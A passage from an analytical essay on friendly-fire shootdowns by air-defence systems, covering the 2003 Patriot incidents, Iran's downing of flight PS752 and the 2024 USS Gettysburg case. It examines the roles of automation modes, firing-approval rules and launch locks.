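Better communications would have been a more reliable protection. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for its return, but the planners had increased the risk by writing that procedure without allowing for the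 positions of the Patriot batteries.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a simpler explanation. Its investigators blamed the transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" without negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The transponder did fail, but transponders fail regularly, and the British list shows how many other protections must also be missing for such a failure to kill anyone.

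Someone probably decided to fire at the Tornado. The British summary describes a crew who considered a particular track and launched at it, although it doesn't specify the battery's mode. If the battery was in automatic mode, it would have fired without the crew's approval unless they used their minute to stop it.

Either way, the crew's choice mattered, because the Board found that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would probably have saved two lives, even if the crew had never worked out what the object was. But the Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and taught them to recognise generic threats but not false alarms.

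It is uncertain how long the crew had to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, puts the time at less than ten seconds, though he and the Board may have measured from different points. An officer with a minute could have checked the track's speed or tried the radio relay, but in ten seconds the crew could have done little more than agree or refuse.

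### The F-16 and the empty control station

On 24 March an American F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf when a Patriot radar locked onto it. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one, according to a Central Command statement reported in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

Government Executive reports that the crew had left the battery to operate automatically while they took cover, and that the battery misidentified the jet as an enemy. If the report is correct, this was the only one of the three incidents in which nobody was at the console.

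It is less clear that the battery was about to fire. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the lock as preparation for a launch. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the paper that the pilot "did the right thing" and may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one. But after the Tornado loss, commanders had ordered launchers onto standby, in which they cannot fire. If that order had already reached this battery, it could not have fired on the jet while its crew was away.

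Other pilots had similar encounters. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the writer Lambeth, who reported that "more than a few" aircrews had to break a Patriot's radar lock. They released chaff to confuse the radar, manoeuvred hard and made frantic calls asking AWACS radar planes to get the battery to drop the lock. These calls gave people outside the battery a chance to correct a mistake before a launch, but only if the pilot noticed the lock and reached someone in time.

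The weapon that hit the battery was an anti-radiation missile, which the self-defence rule was meant to stop. Within two days, one Patriot crew had fired at a friendly jet misidentified as an anti-radiation missile, and another battery had failed to stop a real one.

### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

The standby order was meant to restore a human check without giving up automatic mode. A Patriot battery could still detect a ballistic missile, classify it and select it for engagement, but it could not fire an interceptor until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before the system fired.

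A person controlled firing by changing the launchers' status, rather than by approving fire at a particular track. Making the launchers ready also released any engagement the computer had waiting, so a person could order them readied without realising that this was also an order to fire.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another Navy pilot were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk in two F/A-18s. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's control station, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes this sequence, based on Central Command's summary.

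The agreement between the two batteries made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But both batteries used the same type of radar and the same kind of software, so one source of interference could have misled both. If it did, the second report added much less evidence than a separate report normally would.

The tactical director at the battalion then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement, and either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The computer fired two PAC-3 interceptors as soon as a launcher was available, and White was killed.

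Riggs's sources describe much the same events from the battery's side. The track had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery, and it didn't look like any of the earlier false tracks. An operator could have opened a page of extra data to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had looked. A few seconds later the screens showed a destroyed missile, and the crews celebrated.

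The official summary is more consistent with a decision to fire. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC report, quotes the summary as saying that the control station's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile". They ordered the battery "to launch status", and two interceptors launched. The investigators added that the staff had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. The Washington Post simplifies this to the command centre ordering the launch.

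If the director ordered a launch, a person wrongly decided to fire, but if the order was only to get ready to fire, the computer chose the moment and the target. The official phrase "launch status" fits Hawley's version of the order. Hawley also had good sources, because he and his colleagues read inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the case. The two versions may differ less than they seem to, since the staff could have believed that they would have to fire within seconds even though the director had not yet ordered it.

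By Hawley's account, no human decided to fire at the F/A-18. The director changed the launchers' status, the battery obeyed, and the computer fired. Semi-automatic mode might not have saved White, since officers who believed that a missile was about to hit their own troops would probably have approved the shot. But it would have given them a few more seconds, and they could have opened a page with data that could have exposed the mistake.

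### Should someone have aborted the missiles?

An Army board of inquiry blamed the tactical director for not terminating the engagement while the interceptors were in flight. It concluded that there had been enough evidence to do so, and recommended that a general reprimand the director.

Hawley thought this was unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias, in which people who know how an event ended overrate how predictable it was. He argued that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, under commanders who wanted them to trust the system. He has never believed that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

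The timing supports him. White reported two launches by radio and tried to evade the missiles, Navy officials told his father. The missiles hit White less than ten seconds later. In that time the director would have had to realise that the launchers had fired, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, order the missiles aborted and get a crew to carry out the order.

The weeks before the launch offer better grounds for criticism than the seconds after it. According to Riggs, this battalion had seen false missiles often enough to suspect another, and the means of checking was available. That is a stronger reason to check the track before doing anything with the launchers than to punish someone for not aborting afterwards. Central Command evidently disagreed with the board. Its spokeswoman said in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father said that he didn't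 hold the soldiers responsible.

### Postol's explanation of the false missiles

It is still uncertain what the radars detected. Central Command wrote that the batteries had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. On this account, the PAC-3s flew towards where the missile should have been, switched on their seekers and found the F/A-18 instead. The Army's history of its air defence in the war also mentions interference as a possible contributor to the loss of an American jet, according to Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

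Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, exposed Patriot's poor performance in 1991. His paper *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* explains how an ordinary aircraft could cause Patriot to detect a ballistic missile that wasn't there. The explanation depends on two Patriot radars working near each other in the same mode.

A radar measures distance by sending out a pulse and timing its echo. A second radar's pulse can bounce off the same aircraft and reach the first radar slightly later than the first radar's own echo. If the first radar can't distinguish the two, it treats the delay as extra distance and shows a second object behind the real one.

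Postol gives the extra path as *dL = c·dt + dR*, where *c* is the speed of light, *dt* is the time difference between the two pulses and *dR* is any difference in the distances they travel. The radar halves the total path to calculate range, so the false object appears *dL*/2 beyond the aircraft. Postol's example uses a delay of 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so if *dR* is small, the false object appears about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft.

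The false object lies on the same line of sight as the aircraft but further away, so it appears higher when the radar is looking upwards. As the aircraft crosses the sky, the line of sight swings and the false object seems to move faster than the aircraft. Postol calculated that for certain heights and certain distances between the radars, the false object's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of an Iraqi Al Samoud missile. The computer would then correctly match the track to that of a ballistic missile, although nothing was there.

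This explanation fits several of the known facts. Many of the coalition's Patriot units were close together, and John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned for so many to operate near each other. If the false tracks depended on the exact positions and timing of several radars, that would also explain why the Raytheon trainer couldn't reproduce them.

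But it is still a guess, as the title says. Postol didn't have the radar recordings, and Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working that night. The explanation also does little to explain the Tornado shootdown, because the British investigators traced that label to a real aircraft that met the computer's criteria.

Postol also criticised how the interceptors behaved. He told MIT Technology Review that they should have searched only a limited area around the expected target, yet they made large course corrections to reach the jets. This criticism matters for the F/A-18 because, if the PAC-3s had searched for a ballistic missile and flown on when they found none, the false track and the misunderstood order would have wasted two interceptors without killing anyone.

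### What the investigators recommended

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode IV performed poorly, and Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS planes lacked a shared picture of the sky. The third was that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but the war lasted 30 days and included only nine engagements of ballistic missiles.

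The Board still called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Board was sure of eight hits and thought the ninth probable. The Board recommended giving operators more control. Its classified full report, in a passage quoted by Hawley, also recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

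The general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, rather than reconstruct each incident again. In 2004 the team traced the problem to what it called "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated everything they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what that included or testing whether people could do it.

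The team thought the Army had made this worse by neglecting the known misclassification fault, and through what the inquiry documents called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". The Army's board of inquiry concluded that crews with so little training should not be operating such a deadly system.

The laboratory recommended redesigning the system so that soldiers would make the final decisions, and building more expert crews. The Army responded with new software and a larger battalion command post, because "two people inside a van" could no longer manage the job. The command post was modelled on the control room of an Aegis cruiser. When the Army tested both in 2006, mistaken shots at friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software still left out most of the human problems.

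Hawley also criticised his own profession. Human factors specialists had been assessing Patriot for about 20 years, mostly by checking controls and displays and collecting questionnaires, and had missed the operators' gradual loss of control. The laboratory's conclusions are more credible because they include this failure by its researchers' own field.

### One in 20,000, or almost one in five

Patriots mistakenly fired on friendly jets twice in about 41,000 flights, so a pilot about to take off had roughly a one in 20,000 chance of being shot down by one. American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets, so 18 percent were fratricides. An officer looking at a missile symbol and deciding whether to fire should care much more about that percentage.

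The gap exists because friendly flights were so common and enemy missiles so rare. The Board put the ratio at about 4,000 to one. With only nine correct engagements to compare them with, even two mistakes made up a large share. If the two mistakes had occurred in wars with different numbers of real missiles, the results would have looked like this:

| Ballistic missiles engaged | Mistaken engagements | Share that were mistakes |
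|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 9 (the actual number) | 2 | 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

The hardware, software and crews could be the same in every row. The same design can look reckless in a war with nine missiles and sensible in one with 900, and Safeguard's logic was written for something closer to the larger war. To bring the share down to 1 percent in Iraq, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights, some 22 times lower than its actual rate.

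These figures are rough. With only two events, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 6,000 to one in 170,000 flights. Many flights probably never came near a Patriot, and others passed several. If the F/A-18's track came from interference, the number of radars operating close together may have mattered as much as the number of aircraft.

The 18 percent also counts only engagements, and by then people had had some chance to intervene. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If there were 200, against the nine real missiles that Patriot engaged, about 96 percent of the missile tracks were false. Only one or two of the false tracks led to a launch.

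Something was filtering out the false tracks. Some may have vanished too quickly to engage, or pointed at empty desert that the battery had no reason to defend. The standby order would have stopped the battery from firing at others. But if Riggs's sources are right about what happened next, operators did at least part of the filtering.

Soon after White's death, they said, the screens of another battery, about 100 miles further south, began showing his wingman's F/A-18 as a ballistic missile too. Its officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the data and didn't fire. The following day, while the battery that had shot down White was out of contact with the battalion, its screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Its officers had the authority to shoot but didn't, because they no longer trusted the system.

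The sources were anonymous, and Riggs's team had left the battery before any of this happened. If the account is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the view that operators merely approved whatever the computer proposed. The battery that held fire on the wingman was further from the front and had more time. The other battery had just learned from disastrous experience that the screens could be wrong. Both cases fit Hawley's argument that a person's ability to supervise a machine depends on time and experience.

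### Did restricted authority protect aircraft?

Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003, but it shot down two. The orders did not protect them because their tracks were labelled as missiles. The Tornado's track fell under the exception for self-defence, and the F/A-18's fell under the main mission of ballistic missile defence.

The restriction may still have prevented many other losses. Mode IV often failed to identify friendly aircraft, and a crew with a general role against aircraft would have had to decide what to do about each one that didn't answer. If crews obeyed the order, friendly jets would be hit mainly when they were misclassified. The two known shootdowns fit this, since neither began with a crew firing at a track they believed was an aircraft.

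Riggs understood that before the second loss, a battalion could launch without asking a higher headquarters. Afterwards the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile would often arrive before a battery could get permission to fire.

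No Patriot fired again in that war, but this is weaker evidence that restricted authority works than it first appears. The two mistakes came in roughly the first two weeks. At that rate, one would expect about two more in the remaining 16 days, and the chance of having none by luck would be around one in ten.

But crews had also become wary. The battery with 15 false missiles held its fire even though it still believed it had permission to shoot. The new order may not have reached it yet, in which case its crew held back without being told to. Iraq also stopped launching ballistic missiles, so crews had less reason to expect one or to believe the next symbol they saw.

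The order's drawback also stayed hidden because no missiles came. Patriot crews had only about 90 seconds to detect and engage some Iraqi rockets. Hawley thought it was lucky that no more missiles came.

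## Flight PS752: did the rule on who may fire restrain the crew?

After Patriot batteries shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force barred them from firing without its specific permission. By Iran's account, a similar rule applied to the Iranian crew that shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. The crew's operator tried to report the target to his superiors, got no reply and fired two missiles.

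Most of the evidence about the crew comes from Iran. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020) gave a first outline, and Iran's accident investigators published their final report in March 2021. Canada, which had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, published the main reply that June, the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). Iran's investigators had access to the witnesses and recordings but treated the military's actions as outside their job. Canada's team of officials concentrated on the military and could use classified intelligence as well as public evidence, but it couldn't question the crew or examine the vehicle.

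### High alert beside an open airport

On 3 January an American drone strike near Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior commander in Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. At about 2 a.m. on 8 January, Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and expected the United States to strike back. The Guards, who run their own air defences alongside the regular military's, had placed mobile missile units around Tehran. One, a short-range Tor-M1, had reached Bidkaneh, west of the city, at about midnight.

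Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said later that crews were on their highest alert and "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". The air defence network had warned them several times of incoming cruise missiles. No American attack came that night.

Tehran's international airport stayed open. The Iranian military had rated the risk of misidentifying an airliner as "very high" near the Iraqi border but "low" for flights leaving Tehran. From about 4 a.m., its one precaution for those flights was to require military approval before an airliner started its engines, so that the air defence network would know which departures were civil. Controllers asked for approval for PS752 at 05:52 and had it by 05:55, so part of Iran's military knew about the flight some 20 minutes before an air defence unit fired at it.

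According to Iran's investigators, the military repeated its risk assessment with the errors of that night included and again concluded that the flight had been safe to operate. If the assessment reached the same conclusion even after the airliner was shot down, the original "low" rating is very weak evidence of the real danger.

### A radar picture turned by 105 degrees

Iran's explanation starts with a mistake in setting up the vehicle. A mobile radar must be aligned with north before its screen can show true directions. Iran's investigators wrote that the crew moved the Tor-M1 by 100 metres at 04:54, for tactical reasons, and then failed to realign it. They put the error at 107 degrees in the 2020 report and 105 degrees in the final one.

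The error added 107 degrees to every bearing and course the operator saw. The airliner was southeast of the vehicle, at a bearing of 143 degrees, and flying northwest. To the operator, it appeared at 250 degrees, coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, and heading towards Tehran. In *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, the defence journalist Binnie noticed that the Iranian text gives the false course as 52 degrees, while the map gives 56, which matches the arithmetic.

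The misalignment didn't make the missiles miss, because the same vehicle tracks the target and steers the missile, with the same angular error in both. The error mattered only when someone compared the screen with outside information, such as a map of the airways or a warning about the direction of an attack.

The direction error should not have affected the airliner's height or speed on the screen, according to experts who advised the Canadian team. A climbing airliner would still have appeared to climb, although they didn't know how precisely this vehicle displayed height. The operator seems to have given the wrong direction more weight than other readings that were probably correct. The experts suggested that the operator had been assigned a sector to watch, thought it faced Iraq and fixated on whatever appeared in it.

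The Government of Canada gives two answers on how well a crew could have identified the aircraft without help. It writes in one passage that a Tor-M1 in good condition should let an operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner, but in another that the system can't easily do this by itself. The vehicle may have had no IFF equipment, and Russian sets may be unable to query a civil transponder because they use a different radio band. Tor-M1s are also known to carry a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark.

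### Forty-three seconds

The times below come from Iran's final report, except for the take-off, and may be off by a few seconds.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:12 | Flight PS752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The Tor-M1 operator detects it |
| 06:14:19 | He reports the track, but the message doesn't reach the coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the airliner |
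| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner hits the ground |

The operator waited 20 seconds for a reply, received none, and fired. Under the procedures that the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran described, operators who couldn't reach the centre and had received no command to fire were "not authorized to fire". The rule required approval before firing, as Patriot's semi-automatic mode does, but he acted as if he could fire unless told not to, as Patriot does in automatic mode.

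Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to the Iranian timeline, 43 seconds passed between detection and launch, so Hajizadeh may have been counting only the last part of that interval. Both figures are shorter than the minute that British investigators thought the Patriot crew had before firing at the Tornado.

It is unclear why the message failed. Hajizadeh mentioned jamming or a clogged network. Tehran's military prosecutor said nobody had found solid grounds for suspecting a cyberattack, and the Canadian team found no sign of one, or of jamming. The team thought an overload was more likely, because either the radio links had too much traffic or the staff had too many reports to handle. Overload is a serious risk for any approval rule, because a high alert produces more requests just when officers most need to check them.

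### The second missile

The Tor-M1 fired two missiles 30 seconds apart, as security camera footage published by The New York Times confirms. According to Iran, the first missile exploded but the radar stayed locked on. The operator saw the target continue on its path and fired again. The Government of Canada's team interpreted this as "shoot-look-shoot", a deliberate renewed attack, rather than the more common salvo.

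So the operator himself decided to fire twice. By the second decision, he had been following the track for 73 seconds, which fits badly with Hajizadeh's description of one man's "hasty decision". Iran's timeline shows no further attempt to reach the coordination centre between the two launches.

But looking at the result gave him no new reason for doubt. His radar could show that the target was still flying, which didn't help him tell whether it was an airliner. A damaged airliner still in flight looks much like a cruise missile that the first shot missed, so the pause may only have convinced him that he needed to fire again.

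Missile experts told the Canadian team that he could probably have stopped either missile after launch by cutting off its radar guidance. The first was in the air for about 17 seconds, and nothing indicates that he tried to stop either one.

The effect of the second missile is still uncertain. The vehicle displayed a message that the strike had failed, but the video appears to show an explosion. Iran's investigators attributed the crash to the first missile.

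### Nine flights that left unharmed

Nine other airliners left the same airport unharmed that morning before PS752, eight of them after Iran had attacked the bases in Iraq.

Whether the Tor-M1 crew saw the earlier departures depends on a disputed claim. Iran's investigators wrote that the vehicle was on standby from its move at 04:54 until 06:07, five minutes before PS752 took off. Standby usually means the radar is off. If it was off, the crew fired at the first departure they saw after the misalignment.

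The Canadian team found this hard to believe of a unit on the highest alert. One possible reason is that a crew expecting an American strike might want to stay hidden from anti-radiation missiles, but Iran did not give this explanation or any details.

If the radar was on, the crew could have seen four departures that appeared to come from the wrong direction, at 05:00, 05:07, 05:17 and 05:39. The misalignment may also have begun earlier than Iran says. This kind of vehicle doesn't normally need realigning after driving 100 metres, but it can lose its orientation if a crew shuts it down to carry it on a trailer. If that happened here, the error could date from the unit's arrival at midnight, and all nine departures might have appeared in the wrong place.

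In Iran's version, the crew of the misaligned unit had to apply the approval rule only once, and broke it. In Canada's version, they let at least four airliners pass first. They may have asked the coordination centre, which told them what the tracks were. If so, the rule worked several times and failed when the message didn't get through. But the operator may instead have judged the earlier flights harmless by himself, in which case the rule made no difference to them.

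The evidence for those earlier conversations is weak, because the Canadian team had no public record of any and inferred them from the procedures that Iran described. Also, a flight that stayed outside the vehicle's range would not have tested whether the rule restrained the crew.

### One operator or the command above him?

Hajizadeh accepted responsibility on the Guards' behalf but attributed any fault to "an error by one of our number", the defence publisher Janes reported. Iran's investigators likewise described a chain of four failures (the misalignment, the lost message, the wrong identification and the launch without a command), three of which were the crew's doing.

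The Government of Canada agreed that the operator played a key part, but concluded that a properly functioning command would have prevented the shootdown. A headquarters normally exchanges the directions of tracks with its units, so a mismatch of 105 degrees should have been obvious. The Canadian team thought the officers directly above the crew had very likely missed many chances to notice it in the six hours the vehicle was probably operating. If they had noticed it, they should have ordered the crew to stand down.

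The team also asked why planners had no back-up for the failed link. An overloaded network should have cut off other Tor-M1 units too, but Iran mentioned trouble with only one. And if civil controllers had passed on the flight's details, as Iran maintained, the crew or their commanders should have been able to recognise the aircraft.

This argument is persuasive about the planning. Senior officers put crews who expected an attack beside an open airport, and the danger was clear without secret intelligence. The claim that the immediate commanders missed many chances is weaker, because it assumes the radar was on and the vehicle was exchanging information with a headquarters. Iran never explained where the unit fitted into its network. If the standby claim is true, commanders had only a few minutes to spot the misalignment.

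The Canadian team obtained unconfirmed information that the operator could have been an instructor on the Tor-M1. If he was, more training of the usual kind might not have prevented the mistake. Hawley's case for expert crews depends on the crews having time to think, and this operator had less than a minute.

### What rests on Iran's word

Iran's account needs checking because officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and bulldozers cleared the crash site before foreign investigators could examine it properly. Evidence from other sources supports the account of events visible from outside the vehicle, but very little of the account of what happened inside it.

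| Claim | Support from outside Iran's government |
|---|---|
| The airliner flew a normal course | The airline says its path was routine |
| A Tor-M1 fired | Photographs of missile debris |
| Two launches came 30 seconds apart | Security camera footage |
| The radar was misaligned | Experts found it technically possible |
| The vehicle was on standby until 06:07 | None, and the Canadian team thinks it unlikely |
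| The operator tried to report the track | None |
| Nobody approved the launch | None, but the Canadian team found nothing against it |

The last row matters most for judging the approval rule. The Canadian team thought Iran had probably delegated the authority to fire to a lower level than usual that night, but was very unlikely to have let an operator launch without his command's approval. That is a judgment about how armed forces normally behave. If an officer did approve the shot, or had told crews beforehand to fire when in doubt, the rule wasn't broken and Iran has blamed the operator for a superior's decision.

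In *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021), Canada's accident investigators called Iran's scenario plausible, but said that Iran had provided no evidence for it and hadn't explained why the missiles were launched. Ukraine was harsher, calling the final report a "cynical attempt" to hide the truth (BBC, *Ukraine rejects Iran's final report on downing of flight PS752*).

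A court might establish more, but the international cases are still held up by disputes over jurisdiction. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued Iran at the International Court of Justice in July 2023, accusing it of failing to prevent an attack on civil aviation and failing to prosecute it properly. Iran objected to the court's jurisdiction in January 2025, which suspended the main case.

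The same four countries began a second case in January 2024 at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, over the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's council rejected Iran's objections in March 2025 by 21 votes to four, with eight abstentions. Iran then appealed to the International Court of Justice, which put the ICAO case on hold too. In its application opening the appeal, *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84*, Iran repeated that its forces had fired without authorisation and against mandatory regulations. The four countries filed their answer in March 2026. As of August 2026, PS752 Justice's *Chronology of Justice*, which the victims' families keep, listed no ruling on the substance of either case.

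Neither of the main court verdicts settles the question. An Iranian military court convicted several lower-ranking personnel in 2023, but the victims' families rejected the trial as a sham. An Ontario court ruled in 2021 that the attack was intentional, but Iran took no part in the case, and a month later the Canadian team reported finding no evidence that anyone had planned the attack.

### A rule that the crew could break

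If Iran's account is true, flight PS752 was shot down even though both of the protections that the authority view relies on were in place. Orders forbade the crew to fire without approval, and a person chose to fire at this track.

The rule was stricter than the one for Patriot crews in 2003, because Iran described no exception for self-defence. A Tor-M1 operator who was sure a target was a cruise missile still had to wait for a command. The rule should therefore have protected even a mislabelled airliner, provided the crew obeyed it.

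The approval rule worked only if the crew obeyed it. Such a rule requires a crew to hold fire even when they believe that an attack is coming and that they may be among its first targets. That fear makes them more likely to misidentify an aircraft and also makes the rule harder to follow. Scharre argues for human control on the assumption that people will regain control after a failure, but here the person at the controls bypassed the safeguard.

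Leaving the firing decision to a human did not prevent the shootdown either. By Iran's account, the operator classified the track, tried to report it, waited and then fired. This suggests that his control was more than nominal, because he did more than approve a computer's suggestion. But his information was wrong, and once his message failed to get through, he had no independent source to correct it. Most of the evidence that he made the choice at all also comes from Iran.

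This shows that an order to ask before firing gives little protection if nobody answers and the crew can fire anyway. It doesn't refute the authority view, whose supporters can accept that people will sometimes make a first mistake.

### What a lock would change, and what it would cost

If Iran's account is true, the crew fired without approval, so nothing in the vehicle physically stopped them. The Canadian team mentioned no device on the Tor-M1 that blocks a launch until a headquarters releases it. Janes also reported satellite imagery of a Tor-M1 near the Iranian town of Asaluyeh in 2019 that seemed to be operating independently of any battery, and a vehicle that may have to fight alone needs to be able to fire without outside approval. Alternatively, a lock existed and somebody opened it, but then the launch wasn't as unauthorised as Iran says.

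Unlike a rule against firing, a technical lock prevents an operator from firing until someone else sends a signal. The keyed switch on an Aegis ship is somewhat like such a lock, though the people with the key are aboard. Patriot's standby status in 2003 was also somewhat like one.

If the coordination centre had controlled a lock on firing, flight PS752 would have been saved, because the operator's message never reached the centre and the lock would have stayed on, whatever the operator believed. If the message had arrived, the result would have depended on what the officer there could see. Binnie suggests that the centre might have realised the alignment error, since it had cleared the flight to leave. With civil radar data, the officer could have seen an airliner to the southeast and nothing where the operator reported a missile, but with only the operator's description, the officer would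 probably have released the lock.

The lock would also stop a crew from shooting at a real missile without approval. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second would cross the Tor-M1's 12-kilometre range in 48 seconds, and would cover five of those kilometres during a 20-second wait for approval. That delay may be tolerable while the network is working, but if the network failed, no crew on it could fire, even to save themselves. Iran reportedly had 29 Tor-M1 vehicles in 2018. An enemy who could jam or overload the link to the coordination centre could disable every locked vehicle that depended on it.

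Commanders could soften this with an emergency override that requires two people. A Tor-M1 generally has a crew of three or four, including a vehicle commander, but Iran's investigators wrote almost entirely about the operator. Requiring the vehicle commander to authorise the launch too would at least have made another person look at the track, although he would have seen the same rotated picture.

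A lock based on direction would have failed for the same reason. Some countries with older systems mark civil air routes on their radar screens, and engineers could in principle block launches into those areas. But this crew's screen was turned by 105 degrees, so flight PS752 would have appeared well outside the blocked area.

Closing the airport would have protected the airliner without restricting any launcher. Between the attack on the American bases and PS752's take-off, 15 flights landed there and nine took off, including PS752. Hajizadeh said his units had asked for the airspace to be closed, but the Government of Canada found no support for this claim. The official who led Iran's investigation told a victim's relative that a closure might have warned the Americans of the attack. That could explain why Iran kept the airport open before 2 a.m., but not why it was still open four hours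 later.

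## What stopped the firing after the first mistake?

The operator who shot down flight PS752 fired twice, but both missiles went to the same aircraft. A lock on his launcher might have prevented the first shot. Whatever keeps a first mistake from claiming a second aircraft is a separate matter, and some simple arithmetic makes the incidents easier to compare:

*deaths = people killed per target × targets hit before the firing ends*

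The shootdown of Iran Air flight 655 killed 290 people, and that of PS752 killed 176. Two people died in the British Tornado and one in the US Navy F/A-18 shot down in 2003. The death tolls differ only because the aircraft carried different numbers of people. In each case one aircraft was shot down, and that number depends on how soon someone or something stops the firing.

The formula is only an aid to comparison. It does not count aircraft whose crews eject safely, or people killed by enemy missiles because a battery has stopped firing.

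The five possible limits on the damage can reduce the deaths per mistaken engagement, the number of mistaken engagements, or both. A narrow function mainly limits the deaths per engagement, because an air defence system can kill about one planeload of people per target. It reduces the number of engagements only if the next aircraft doesn't meet the criteria for firing. Engagement authority can reduce both, since an order may rule out whole classes of aircraft or give a headquarters the chance to refuse the next shot. A person who decides on each track can keep the number of mistaken engagements at one by declining to fire again. Physical limits cap that number, for example at 16 targets for a full Patriot battery that fires its PAC-2 missiles in pairs. Correction by others takes time, so its value depends on how fast the unit is shooting in the meantime.

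Chance also affects how many aircraft are lost. Suppose that after each hit there is a fixed probability *q* that the unit will hit another friendly or civilian aircraft before anything stops it. The average number of aircraft lost is then 1/(1 − *q*). If *q* is 10 percent, the average is 1.1 aircraft. At 50 percent it is two, and at 90 percent it is ten. If the missiles run out after 16 targets, the average at 90 percent falls to about eight.

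On these assumptions, four incidents that each stopped at one aircraft are fairly weak evidence of good safeguards. Even if *q* were 30 percent, all four would stop at one aircraft about a quarter of the time.

### The Gettysburg fires on its own carrier's jets

In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. Early on 22 December, local time, the cruiser's crew mistook two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. One missile destroyed a jet and the other narrowly missed the second jet. The crew also targeted a third friendly jet but didn't fire at it. All the airmen survived.

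The Navy published its investigation a year later, with heavy redactions. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake) and poor cohesion across the strike group (the carrier and its escorts).

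The crew faced a real missile threat. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a US official who said that the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that more drones were reported in the air. The Houthis had responded to American air strikes that night sooner than the crew expected.

But the crew knew little about what their own side was doing. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A planned ten-day group exercise had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Nobody from the cruiser helped plan the strikes, and members of its control room team didn't understand when the jets would leave or how they would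 return.

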